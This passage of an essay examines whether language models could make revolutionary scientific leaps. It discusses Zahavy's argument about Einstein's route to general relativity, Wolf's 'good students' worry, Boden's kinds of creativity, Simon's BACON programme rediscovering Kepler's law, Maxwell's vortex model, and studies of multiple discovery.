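Peirce's later version of abduction has a similar gap. In this version, if A would make a surprising fact C a matter of course, there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the premises, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. "Abduction" is a good name for the step of thinking of A, but it doesn't explain how that step happens. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion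 about mathematics, that none of the three inferences alone accounts for new content.

### Why Zahavy thinks language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current large language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even if they had known what Einstein knew.

His first premise is that Newton's theory left almost no error to learn from. A model learns by reducing the difference between its predictions and the data, and Newton's predictions were already extremely accurate. The known exception was Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifted by an unexplained 43 seconds of arc per century, about the width of a small coin seen from a hundred metres. A system trained only to fit the data would probably have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan, as the astronomers did. The measurements that made general relativity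 convincing, such as the bending of starlight in 1919, came after the theory.

Zahavy aims this premise at the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and others who treat discovery as compression, the search for a short description that reproduces many observations. He considers the reply that Einstein was compressing the theory rather than the data, by unifying inertia and gravity. Zahavy answers that simplicity often becomes visible only afterwards. Curved geometry complicated the theory for years before simplifying it.

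The second premise is that nobody can deduce axioms, because deduction starts from them. Zahavy grants that a modern model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and could even find a mistaken assumption by trying different subsets of them.

If neither induction nor deduction produced the axioms, some other step did. Zahavy argues that this step was simulating a physical experience. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift far out in space, accelerating steadily upwards. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so to him they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. He cannot distinguish the lift's acceleration from gravity, and Einstein concluded that the two are the same phenomenon. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", a term from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani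 for thinking by doing. A language model processes words about falling but has no experience of things that fall, so Zahavy considers it "structurally incapable" of this step. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper under the heading *Position* with an unchanged abstract. But The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, includes a concession that the January preprint lacks. There, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching a patient's symptoms to a known disease, and denies only that they can invent a cause for which no verbal template exists. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since a model that could do no abduction would be useless for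 diagnosis. Evidence that AI systems propose good hypotheses, which *The Socratic PAUSE* cites as a reason to think the limit debatable, may not count against it. The argument then depends largely on whether general relativity really is an example of inventing such a cause.

### The path to general relativity, 1907 to 1915

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of relativity. Einstein's 1905 theory, special relativity, covered observers moving at constant velocity. While writing the review, he checked whether the branches of physics fitted the theory. Electrodynamics needed no changes and mechanics needed some. Gravity was difficult to fit because Newton's force acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light.

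During this work Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. It led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that a uniform gravitational field has the same local effects as acceleration. In Newton's theory, a body has an inertial mass mᵢ, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass m₉, which determines how hard gravity pulls on it. In a field of strength g, the body accelerates at

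a = (m₉ / mᵢ) g

Everything falls at the same rate only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for every body. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two masses should agree, but they must if gravity and acceleration are the same thing.

Einstein then worked out what else the principle implied. A beam of light crossing a lift that is accelerating upwards seems to curve downwards, because the lift gains speed as the light crosses. Light must therefore also curve in a gravitational field. By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging fields in which gravity bends light and slows clocks.

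In the summer of 1912 Einstein realised he needed the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. Grossmann identified the right object, the Riemann tensor, which measures how a space curves, and the two came very close to the final equations. But any new theory had to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging, and they wrongly concluded that this one didn't, because they had made a false assumption about what such a field looks like. They abandoned the correct approach and in 1913 published a different theory, the *Entwurf* ("sketch"), with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning. Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated that the theory accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 43 seconds of arc. Einstein kept it for two more years anyway, much as Kuhn would expect of a normal scientist.

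In 1915 he gave it up. It failed on Mercury, it could not handle rotation, and his proof that no other equations were possible turned out to be flawed. He went back to requiring that the equations hold in every coordinate system and, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The paper of 18 November derived Mercury's motion correctly. The paper of 25 November contained the final equations:

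Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, calculated from gᵢₖ, which gives the distance and time between neighbouring events. On the right, Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and the constant κ determines how much curvature they produce.

Very little of this looks like a jump. The equivalence principle came early, in 1907, and apparently quickly. Einstein spent the remaining eight years on calculation, borrowed mathematics, and a mistaken approach that he later corrected. Zahavy himself likens the search of 1913 to 1915 to what current AI systems do well, so his case rests mainly on the equivalence principle.

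### Was there really nothing to learn from?

Zahavy is right that the data showed almost no error in Newton's theory. But the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and special relativity was also a sign that something was wrong, and it was visible without any new measurement. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could find such a conflict, much as software can flag faulty code, but he argues that finding an error is different from fixing it.

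The historical record supports him on that point. Henri Poincaré, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström all tried to reconcile gravity with relativity before 1915. Nordström's theory removed the conflict, but it wrongly predicted that gravity would not bend light, and it shifted Mercury's orbit in the wrong direction. So removing the conflict was not enough to identify the right theory. But the conflict did prompt several physicists to look for one, and it could have prompted a machine to do the same.

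Mercury also mattered more than Zahavy allows. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain the planet's motion with a new theory of gravity. A single small discrepancy would never suggest curved spacetime, but it can rule out proposed theories, and Mercury's helped do that in 1915.

A Newtonian can set inertial and gravitational mass equal and every prediction comes out right, so a system that only reduces its prediction errors has no reason to investigate why they agree. Einstein did investigate, and he said that his happiest thought gave the law that all bodies fall alike "a deep physical meaning". The surprising fact that Peirce's abduction requires was therefore already in the textbooks, measured to nine decimal places. Zahavy's argument is good against learning from prediction errors alone, but weaker against a language model asked to look for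 unexplained coincidences in accepted theories. The model would still have to pick this one out from many that mean nothing.

There may also be another way to reach the theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later got to the same equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, the graviton. This is a real problem for the claim that the lift was essential. But Feynman had a quantum field theory that nobody had in 1907, and he already knew the equations he was trying to reach, which makes a second derivation much easier to find.

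### Does the jump need a body?

Zahavy's evidence that the jump needs physical experience is mostly Einstein's account of his own thinking, including his remark that words seemed to play no role in it. Self-reports like this, and like the sudden insights that Kuhn's scientists described, are weak evidence of what the thinking required.

Another problem with the lift example is that Newton's laws predict exactly what the imagined physicist sees, though Zahavy writes that the Newtonian framework offered no satisfying explanation for it. Once released, the objects keep the speed they had while the floor speeds up, so objects released together from the same height meet the floor at the same time. In the *Principia*, Newton proved more generally that if forces accelerate a group of bodies equally and in the same direction, the bodies' motions relative to one another don't change. Anyone could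 therefore use Newton's laws to calculate what happens in the lift without imagining how it feels. Einstein's contribution was to treat the resemblance between acceleration and gravity as exact and extend it to all of physics, including light and clocks.

That is remarkable, but it doesn't obviously require a body. In another reply that Balani and Panda describe, Michael Farmer calls this kind of step "identity abduction", in which someone recognises that two independently developed structures are the same. He thinks a diagram can be enough to prompt it. A simulated world might not help much either, because whether light bends in the simulation depends on the laws its builders put in, or on the footage it learned from.

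Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck. In 1900 Planck derived the spectrum of a hot object's radiation by assuming that energy comes in units of hf, the product that Einstein later used in his photoelectric law. No bodily sensation suggests that energy comes in units. Balani and Panda say, as many textbooks do, that Planck was responding to the infinite energy that classical physics predicted at high frequencies. Historians generally say instead that new measurements at long wavelengths had contradicted the accepted formula, and that Planck found one that fitted and then needed a way to derive it. Planck's jump therefore started from data, but it is still a good example of one that didn't draw on bodily experience.

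In place of a body, Balani and Panda propose that a system can produce a new axiom only if being wrong costs it something physically:

∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0

Here ε is the size of the error and E_cost is the physical cost of the operation, so the condition requires larger errors to have a higher physical cost. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because a false sentence takes as much computation as a true one. They cite tests in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while a measure of its uncertainty about the next word hardly changed. This suggests that the model gave little indication that its answers had become less reliable, which would be a serious weakness in a scientist.

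It doesn't follow that the burden must be physical. Nothing suggests that Planck's brain used more energy because classical physics was wrong. The hardships that Balani and Panda describe are years of failed attempts and, for his contemporary Ludwig Boltzmann, hostile colleagues. An agent can also find out that it is wrong by running a test and reading the output. Balani and Panda propose experiments that could refute their condition but have not run them.

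*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) reports an experiment on one small part of the jump, testing whether a model can drop the answer that comes naturally to it when that answer is ruled out. In the simplest version, the model has to fill in a missing set that links two known objects, and the natural answer is a set with one element. But the set must have an operation that changes something, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the element linked to the first object in place. The set may have at most three elements. A single element leaves nothing to change, and with two elements, keeping one in place forces the other to stay in place too. The only solution is a set of three elements in which the operation swaps the two that aren't linked to the first object.

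Across fourteen models, only one of 13,300 answers given under constraints that ruled out the natural answer gave it anyway. On one set of problems, three of the models were also correct in 159 of 162 trials. Without the constraints, the same three had given the natural answer 106 times out of 108, so they were abandoning a default. This is decent evidence that language models can abandon the most obvious continuation. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer. Nobody gave Einstein a list of constraints that ruled out Newtonian physics, and much of his achievement was deciding what the constraints should be.

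### Special relativity was almost finished

General relativity suits Zahavy's argument better than most revolutions. Special relativity, which Einstein published ten years earlier, came out of a crisis in which many predictions had failed. Physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular arms and recombined them. The interference pattern should have shifted by several tenths of a fringe as they turned the apparatus, but it moved far less. *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (Giacomini, 2025) describes this and later failures, including a 1903 search for a twisting force on a charged capacitor, as parts of a wider crisis in electrodynamics.

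Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and changed other things. He proposed that bodies contract in the direction of their motion, and in 1895 he introduced a "local time" for moving systems:

t′ = t − vx/c²

Here t is the true time in the ether, v the speed of the system, x the position and c the speed of light. The earth orbits the sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. So two events that happen at the same true time, but one light-second apart along the earth's path, differ by a ten-thousandth of a second in local time. Lorentz saw local time mainly as an aid to calculation.

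Poincaré went further. In a lecture in St. Louis in September 1904, he listed the principle of relativity among the basic principles of physics and suggested that physicists might need a new mechanics in which nothing travels faster than light. By early June 1905 he had corrected Lorentz's equations and found the rule for adding velocities. Einstein submitted his own paper on 30 June.

According to Weinstein (2025), in *Convergences and Divergences*, Einstein's contribution was to derive the equations from two postulates and drop the ether. The postulates were that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that light always has the same speed. His procedure for synchronising clocks looked much like Poincaré's. A light signal leaves one clock, reflects off a second and returns. The clocks are synchronised if the second clock's reading at the moment of reflection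 is halfway between the first clock's readings at departure and return. Poincaré regarded the resulting time as a useful convention, distinct from the true time of the ether, while Einstein took it to be what time meant and rejected any separate true time.

Historians still argue about whether Einstein had read Poincaré's recent work before he published special relativity in 1905. Poincaré's 1904 Saint Louis lecture was easy to obtain, but "availability is not influence", as Giacomini (2026) writes in *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*. The answer may not matter much for understanding how revolutionary thinking works. If Einstein had read the recent work, he was finishing what other people had started, and if he hadn't, two people reached nearly the same equations independently within weeks of each other. Either way, physicists were already close to the theory. Einstein thought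 so too, and in 1955 he wrote to his biographer Carl Seelig that the special theory (he underlined "special") had been "ripe for discovery in 1905".

Poincaré had nearly all the parts of special relativity but did not put them together as Einstein did, which is probably the best evidence in this episode for a special kind of thinking. But the step he missed was to discard the distinction between true time and local time, which no experiment could detect. Poincaré was one of the greatest mathematicians of his age, so it is hard to see what mental ability he could have lacked for this. More likely he was attached to the ether, which fits Kuhn's view of why newcomers tend to make the revolutions. A machine has no career built on the ether, but a language model trained on the physics of 1904 would have learned from authors who nearly all took the ether for granted.

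### Are geniuses just better students?

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* (2025) centres on this worry. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had always been an excellent student who could predict exam questions. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, who could not invent much that wasn't already in a book and found it hard to question what he had learned. He concludes that it is a mistake to think of Newton or Einstein as scaled-up good students, because good students answer questions, while geniuses ask ones that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. He thinks AI companies will end up with "yes-men on servers" if current trends continue, because they are training and testing their models to be good students.

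Wolf was replying to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Wolf's summary makes the claim considerably bolder by extending it to all of science.

Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique, may drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. This is reasonable evidence that talent matters, but Wolf could accept all of it, since he doubts only that exams measure this talent. Amodei also defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant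 fields and asks what would follow. Wolf asks whether current methods will produce such a system, so they disagree more about training than about science.

Amodei and Wolf both use the example of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that won Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier the 2020 chemistry prize. Amodei says that biologists had known of the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it, so smarter researchers might have got there sooner. Wolf tells a similar story to show how rarely anyone asks the right question. But in 1987 biologists had found only some odd repeated stretches of DNA, of unknown purpose. In 2007 they showed experimentally that these belonged to an immune system, and in 2012 Doudna and Charpentier published their tool. In between, Charpentier's group discovered a second RNA molecule that the system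 needs. The question was therefore overlooked for five years at most, and an essential discovery was made during that time, so the case is weaker evidence for both arguments than Amodei and Wolf suppose.

Wolf's other examples also need qualification. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the polytechnic in Zurich, but Einstein was sixteen, about two years younger than most candidates, and did well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also admires the courage it took to assume that the speed of light is the same for everyone. The assumption did take some courage, but Maxwell's equations already contained a fixed speed, and experimenters had looked for variation in it for years without finding any. A list of geniuses who struggled at school also leaves out the ones who didn't.

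The remaining argument is about incentives. A model trained to give the answers its examiners expect may learn not to contradict them, and this probably affects its usefulness in research. But Wolf's claim is weaker than Zahavy's. He says that AI won't produce revolutions until someone finds a way to reward models for questioning what they have learned, which leaves open the possibility that someone will. He proposes giving a model a recent discovery that it could not know about and seeing whether it starts to ask the right questions. This test would at least distinguish between the two views.

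### Changing the space of ideas

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offered a more exact way to say what Wolf's good students lack. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when biologists turned a bacterial defence into a gene editor. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a way of thinking allows. Most normal science is exploratory. Transformational creativity changes the space, so that people can think things they could not think before. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé. Chemists were used to thinking of molecules as open chains, and he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring.

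Special relativity is transformational on this account, because no theory with absolute time could include it. Boden thought a program could transform its own space of ideas by changing the rules that generate them, but that judging which of the new ideas were good would be harder to automate. Zahavy worries that a machine would never come up with the equivalence principle. Boden's view suggests that a machine might produce it among many other ideas and fail to recognize that it was worth eight years of work.

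The line between exploring a space and transforming it is also less clear than it first seems. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, who formalized Boden's ideas in 2006, argued that transforming a space amounts to exploring a larger one, the space of possible rules. For example, special relativity is impossible within the space of theories that assume absolute time, but it lies within the larger space of all possible assumptions about space and time, and someone who starts from Lorentz's theory can reach it by deleting an assumption. If Wiggins is right, revolutionary thinking may differ from ordinary thinking mainly in how large a space it has to search and how little there is to guide it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had long held a similar view of scientific discovery.

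## Can ordinary problem solving explain revolutions?

Simon thought that scientists need no special process to make even the greatest discoveries. He had helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, and in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) he attacked Popper's claim that no logical method produces new ideas. Simon agreed that no method can guarantee a true theory. But he distinguished finding a pattern in the data one already has from predicting that the pattern will continue. Justifying the prediction is notoriously hard, but a scientist doesn't have to do that to look for the pattern. Some ways of looking are faster than others, so there can be a theory of how to look well.

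In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) gives an example from his own work. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. These fractions are 1/(1×2), 1/(2×3) and 1/(3×4), so the share of words that occur i times is 1/(i(i+1)). Simon found this formula by playing with the fractions, then looked for a process that would produce it. He found one by imagining an author who adds words to a book one at a time.

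Most people accept that a computer could do this sort of thing but doubt that such work can add up to a revolution. In *Computerized Creativity*, a review of a book by Simon and three co-workers, the philosopher Thagard wrote that one of the most common objections to AI is that a computer might play chess or diagnose illnesses but would never discover the theory of relativity.

### Searching without a map

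Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Żytkow's *Scientific Discovery* (1987) argues that programs can model the discovery of scientific laws, even when the discovery seems sudden. Its central idea is the problem space, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* explains as the set of all possible configurations in a domain, such as all the arrangements of pieces on a chessboard. The solver starts from one configuration and applies operators, which turn it into others, until it reaches the goal. There are usually too many configurations to try them all, so the solver uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which step to try next. A heuristic can fail, but it usually works better than random search.

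Experts often hardly need to search, because they recognise the type of problem and know a method that works for it. Novices try things, get stuck and go back. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) noted that normal science resembles the work of experts and revolutionary science the work of novices. They found this ironic but reasonable. Powerful methods depend on knowledge of the subject, which nobody has when the subject is unexplored. Scientists must then use "weak" methods, which work a little on almost any problem, such as generating candidate solutions and testing them, or comparing a candidate with the goal and changing whatever makes them differ.

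If Simon and colleagues are right, a revolutionary uses cruder methods than a normal scientist because nothing better is available, and succeeds less often. This contradicts the usual picture of genius, but it may help explain Kuhn's observation that newcomers make many of the revolutions, since experts lose much of their advantage when they work on unfamiliar problems.

Simon and colleagues accepted that, unlike a laboratory puzzle, a scientific problem occupies many people over many years and often has a vague goal. Before Lavoisier, for instance, it would have been hard to define "the problem of combustion". But they argued that people solve a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones, and that the smaller ones need not involve anything peculiar to science.

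Simon thought sudden insight was only recognition, the process by which a chess player sees a good move. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he added that many discoveries begin when a scientist with the right knowledge notices something unexpected, works out exactly when it happens and then looks for its cause. He believed he had done this himself. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who ran activities there. His economics course had taught him that officials would compare what an extra dollar achieved in each use. Instead, the officials responsible for each use wanted more money for their own, and nobody could have made the comparison anyway. That surprise led him over the next twenty years to the theory of bounded rationality, which describes how people settle for good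 enough decisions when they cannot work out the best one. The theory was central to the work for which he won the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics. His memories are no better as evidence than Einstein's, but they describe a prize-winning idea that grew out of small steps.

### Kepler's third law by hand

Memories can't show whether ordinary steps are enough, so Simon's group wrote programs that took those steps. The best known is BACON, named after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted scientists to build up laws from observations. One of the laws it found was Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P.

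The program needs three rules to find it:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, report a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.

Anyone can follow these rules with a calculator. The table gives distances as multiples of the earth's distance from the sun, and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
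|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Neither D nor P is constant, and they rise together, so the program divides them. D/P isn't constant either. It falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This new quantity rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies again:

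(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

The result is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's law. The rules contain nothing about planets or gravity, and they apply equally to measured quantities and to those the program has just defined.

BACON.4, the version that Simon and colleagues described in 1981, also found the ideal gas law, Ohm's law of electric current and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry. It could also introduce properties that nobody had measured. In one test it received the accelerations of pairs of blocks joined by a spring. The ratio of the accelerations was always 1.20 for blocks A and B, and always 0.80 for A and C. The program assigned 1.20 to B and 0.80 to C, treating these as properties of the individual blocks. It then found that the ratio for B and C was 0.667, which is 0.80/1.20. One number for each block, which physicists call its mass, was therefore enough to account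 for all the pairs.

People can find Kepler's law in much the same way. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 college students the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were, asked them to find a law and recorded them thinking aloud. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close, so this part of the discovery clearly doesn't require someone of Kepler's ability. But Kepler had looked for a connection between distances and periods since the 1590s, and he found this one only in 1618. Most of his difficulty must therefore have been in other parts of the discovery.

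### Who chose the columns?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that the hard part was deciding what to look at. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. He spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits around the five regular solids, such as the cube, and comparing their speeds to musical intervals. BACON's programmers already knew from Kepler's work which two quantities mattered, and they gave the program only those two. Chalmers and colleagues thought Kepler would have needed only hours if someone had given him the same data and told him to look for a simple equation.

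The objection is even stronger for revolutions, because the list depends on one. Before Copernicus, most astronomers did not consider a planet's distance from the sun important, and the earth could not have had a row in the table because they did not count it as a planet. Astronomers had to accept most of the Copernican revolution before anybody could write down the columns, so BACON's work with those columns was normal science.

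The numbers were also tidier than the ones scientists had. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Heeffer points out that the first version of BACON used three imaginary planets, whose figures the programmers admitted they had contrived to fit the law. The 1981 paper presents its table as data that Kepler might have gathered. But its figures for every planet except the earth give the same value of D³/P² to within about one part in 100,000, whereas Kepler's own figures give values that differ by almost 3%. A program with a looser tolerance could probably still find the law in Kepler's figures, because D/P varies between planets by far more than 3%, but it would also accept more false laws.

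Heeffer found a more serious problem with the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water. The law says that the sines of two angles, one in the air and one in the water, always have the same ratio. BACON.4 received the sines. What scientists actually had for centuries was a table of angles by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. For light that enters water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, it gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree down the table. Real light doesn't behave so neatly. Ptolemy seems to have adjusted his measurements with a rule that astronomers commonly used to construct tables. A program that looked for a formula in his data could have found one that fits perfectly:

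r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water, both in degrees. It is the wrong law. Someone had to distrust the best data available before anyone could find the right one, and BACON had no way of doing that. Heeffer still agrees with Simon that discovery is a kind of problem solving. He objects to the idea that scientists mostly do it by looking for patterns in columns of numbers.

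Simon had a partial answer to the complaint about variables. He wrote that an account of any one discovery has to take "everything that has gone before as initial conditions". Kepler, too, inherited his distances and periods, from Copernicus and from Tycho Brahe's observations, and a separate account would have to explain how they got them. Simon also thought that scientists search several spaces, including one of possible ways to represent the problem, so choosing the variables would be another search. He thought a first-rate discovery often has to wait until somebody finds a good representation.

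Simon and Craig Kaplan studied a small case of such a search in *In Search of Insight* (1990). Their puzzle removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Most people try one arrangement after another, but the answer comes easily once they think about colours instead. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can cover the remaining 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. People solved the puzzle faster when the board made the pairing more noticeable, for example when the squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" instead of coloured. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people find the new representation by searching for one, guided by whatever stays the same across their failed attempts.

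This is good evidence that changing one's representation need not be mysterious. But people only had to notice a useful feature that was already on the board, whereas Kepler could not see a planet's average distance from the sun just by looking at the sky. Chalmers and colleagues also rejected a separate module that would supply a program like BACON with ready-made representations, because they thought that perceiving a situation and reasoning about it are a single process in which each changes the other. If so, adding a search for columns before the search for formulas would not be enough.

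AM, another early program, also depended on a good representation that people had chosen before the search began. Written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, it had no definite goal. It started with about 115 ideas from set theory and hundreds of rules for modifying ideas and judging which were interesting. In about an hour of computing it reached the whole numbers, multiplication and the primes. It also produced the famous and still unproved conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This seems much closer to Boden's exploration of a space of ideas than BACON does. But *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and John Seely Brown, traced much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp. Small changes to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics, because the language was already close to the subject.

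Simon and colleagues conceded that neither program had discovered anything new to science, and that until one did, critics could claim that its programmers had given it the necessary knowledge. KEKADA, a later program by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, was more autonomous. It chose experiments, investigated results that conflicted with its expectations, and retraced Hans Krebs's path to discovering how the liver makes urea. Even so, *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990) acknowledged that the program would not have made a good experimental scientist. By then Simon had shown that ordinary search can do several parts of a scientist's job, but neither he nor his critics had shown whether it can do the part that matters most in a revolution.

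### How Maxwell got from vortices to light

Nancy Nersessian, a historian and philosopher of science, tried to supply the missing part in *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008). She reconstructed how James Clerk Maxwell arrived at his theory of electricity and magnetism, a predecessor of the field theories of modern physics. Maxwell had no table to start from, so in papers of 1861 and 1862 he devised an imaginary machine and repeatedly revised it.

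Maxwell began with Michael Faraday's lines of magnetic force, which behave as though they pull along their length and push each other apart sideways. He realised that a fluid full of vortices would do the same, because a spinning body of fluid bulges at the waist and shortens along its axis. But neighbouring vortices that spin in the same direction would grind against each other where they touch. Engineers had already solved this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears that have to turn the same way. So Maxwell put small round particles between the vortices, and he found that a flow of these particles could represent an electric current.

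Maxwell still had to account for static electricity, so he made the vortices elastic, which let the particles shift a little and spring back. Elastic materials carry waves, and he could calculate the speed of waves in this one from electrical measurements. He got 193,088 miles per second, close to the best measurement he had of the speed of light, 195,647. He concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism. A few years later he published the theory again without the vortices and the wheels.

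Nersessian argues that Maxwell reasoned the way everybody does, using analogies, mental pictures and imagining how a mechanism would move, but with much more discipline. Each of his models combined constraints from mechanics and electricity, and so came to include things that were in neither subject before. The small elastic shift that made light possible was a new variable of this kind, which BACON could not have produced. Maxwell introduced it to fix a specific failure in his previous model, and he was trying to be a good Newtonian throughout.

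Published papers don't record exactly what scientists were thinking, and some historians have suspected that Maxwell used the vortices partly to present results he had reached by other means. Nersessian's account also gives less support than Simon's to the view that AI could produce breakthroughs. Even if imagining how things move is ordinary for people, language models could still lack that ability, as Zahavy argues about Einstein's lift.

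### Many small revolutions

Maxwell's theory looks like one large change until it is examined closely and separates into several repairs. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought this was true of revolutions generally. In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* (1970), he compared Kuhn to early nineteenth-century geologists, such as Georges Cuvier, who had explained sudden breaks in the fossil record by worldwide catastrophes. As geologists looked more closely, they found more of these breaks, and smaller ones, until they no longer needed a separate theory of catastrophes. Toulmin believed the same was happening to Kuhn's revolutions. If revolutions happen all the time in small groups of scientists, then in his view they are simply how science changes. He preferred to describe that change as evolution, in which scientists propose many variations on their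 ideas and keep a few.

Kuhn replied in the same volume that the first question about a supposed revolution is for whom it was revolutionary, as he had argued about X-rays. He had never meant size to determine what counts as a revolution. A small group can replace something its members relied on, which is still different from adding to it.

That is a good defence of the difference in results, but it weakens the case for a difference in reasoning. If groups of a few dozen specialists have revolutions fairly often, then many scientists whom nobody calls geniuses must have taken part in them. Toulmin's argument also has a gap, because a long series of small steps can include one that almost nobody manages to take. Poincaré, for example, was only one step from Einstein's version of special relativity but did not take it. The comparison with geology is also weaker now, because ten years after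 Toulmin's essay geologists found evidence that an asteroid had struck the earth when the dinosaurs died out, and they now accept at least one catastrophe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, philosophers still disagree about whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened.

### When several people find the same thing

Several people often make the same great discovery at about the same time, even in revolutions, which would be odd if such discoveries depended on very rare minds. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Heisenberg published one form of quantum mechanics in 1925, and Erwin Schrödinger published another in 1926 that turned out to be equivalent. Kuhn himself wrote an essay in 1959 about four scientists in different parts of Europe who announced the conservation of energy between 1842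 and 1847.

The sociologist Robert Merton collected such cases with Elinor Barber, and reported on 264 of them in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and five or more in the remaining 17. Merton concluded that discoveries come largely when a field is ready for them, but he still thought genius was real. In about 400 papers and addresses by the physicist Lord Kelvin, he found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made, but it had taken 30 other scientists to make them. For Merton, the difference between a genius and other good scientists is a large difference in quantity, because a genius does the work of many of them.

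The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance could produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose that a field is ready for 1,000 discoveries, and that scientists make 1,000 successful attempts, each of which lands on one of the discoveries at random. The expected number of discoveries that exactly k people make is

1,000 × e⁻¹ / k!

This gives 184 discoveries made by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four, close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. Price chose the totals to suit the data, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But the formula also gives 368 discoveries that nobody makes. A discovery can therefore go unmade for a long time, even when the field is ready for it and many people could make it.

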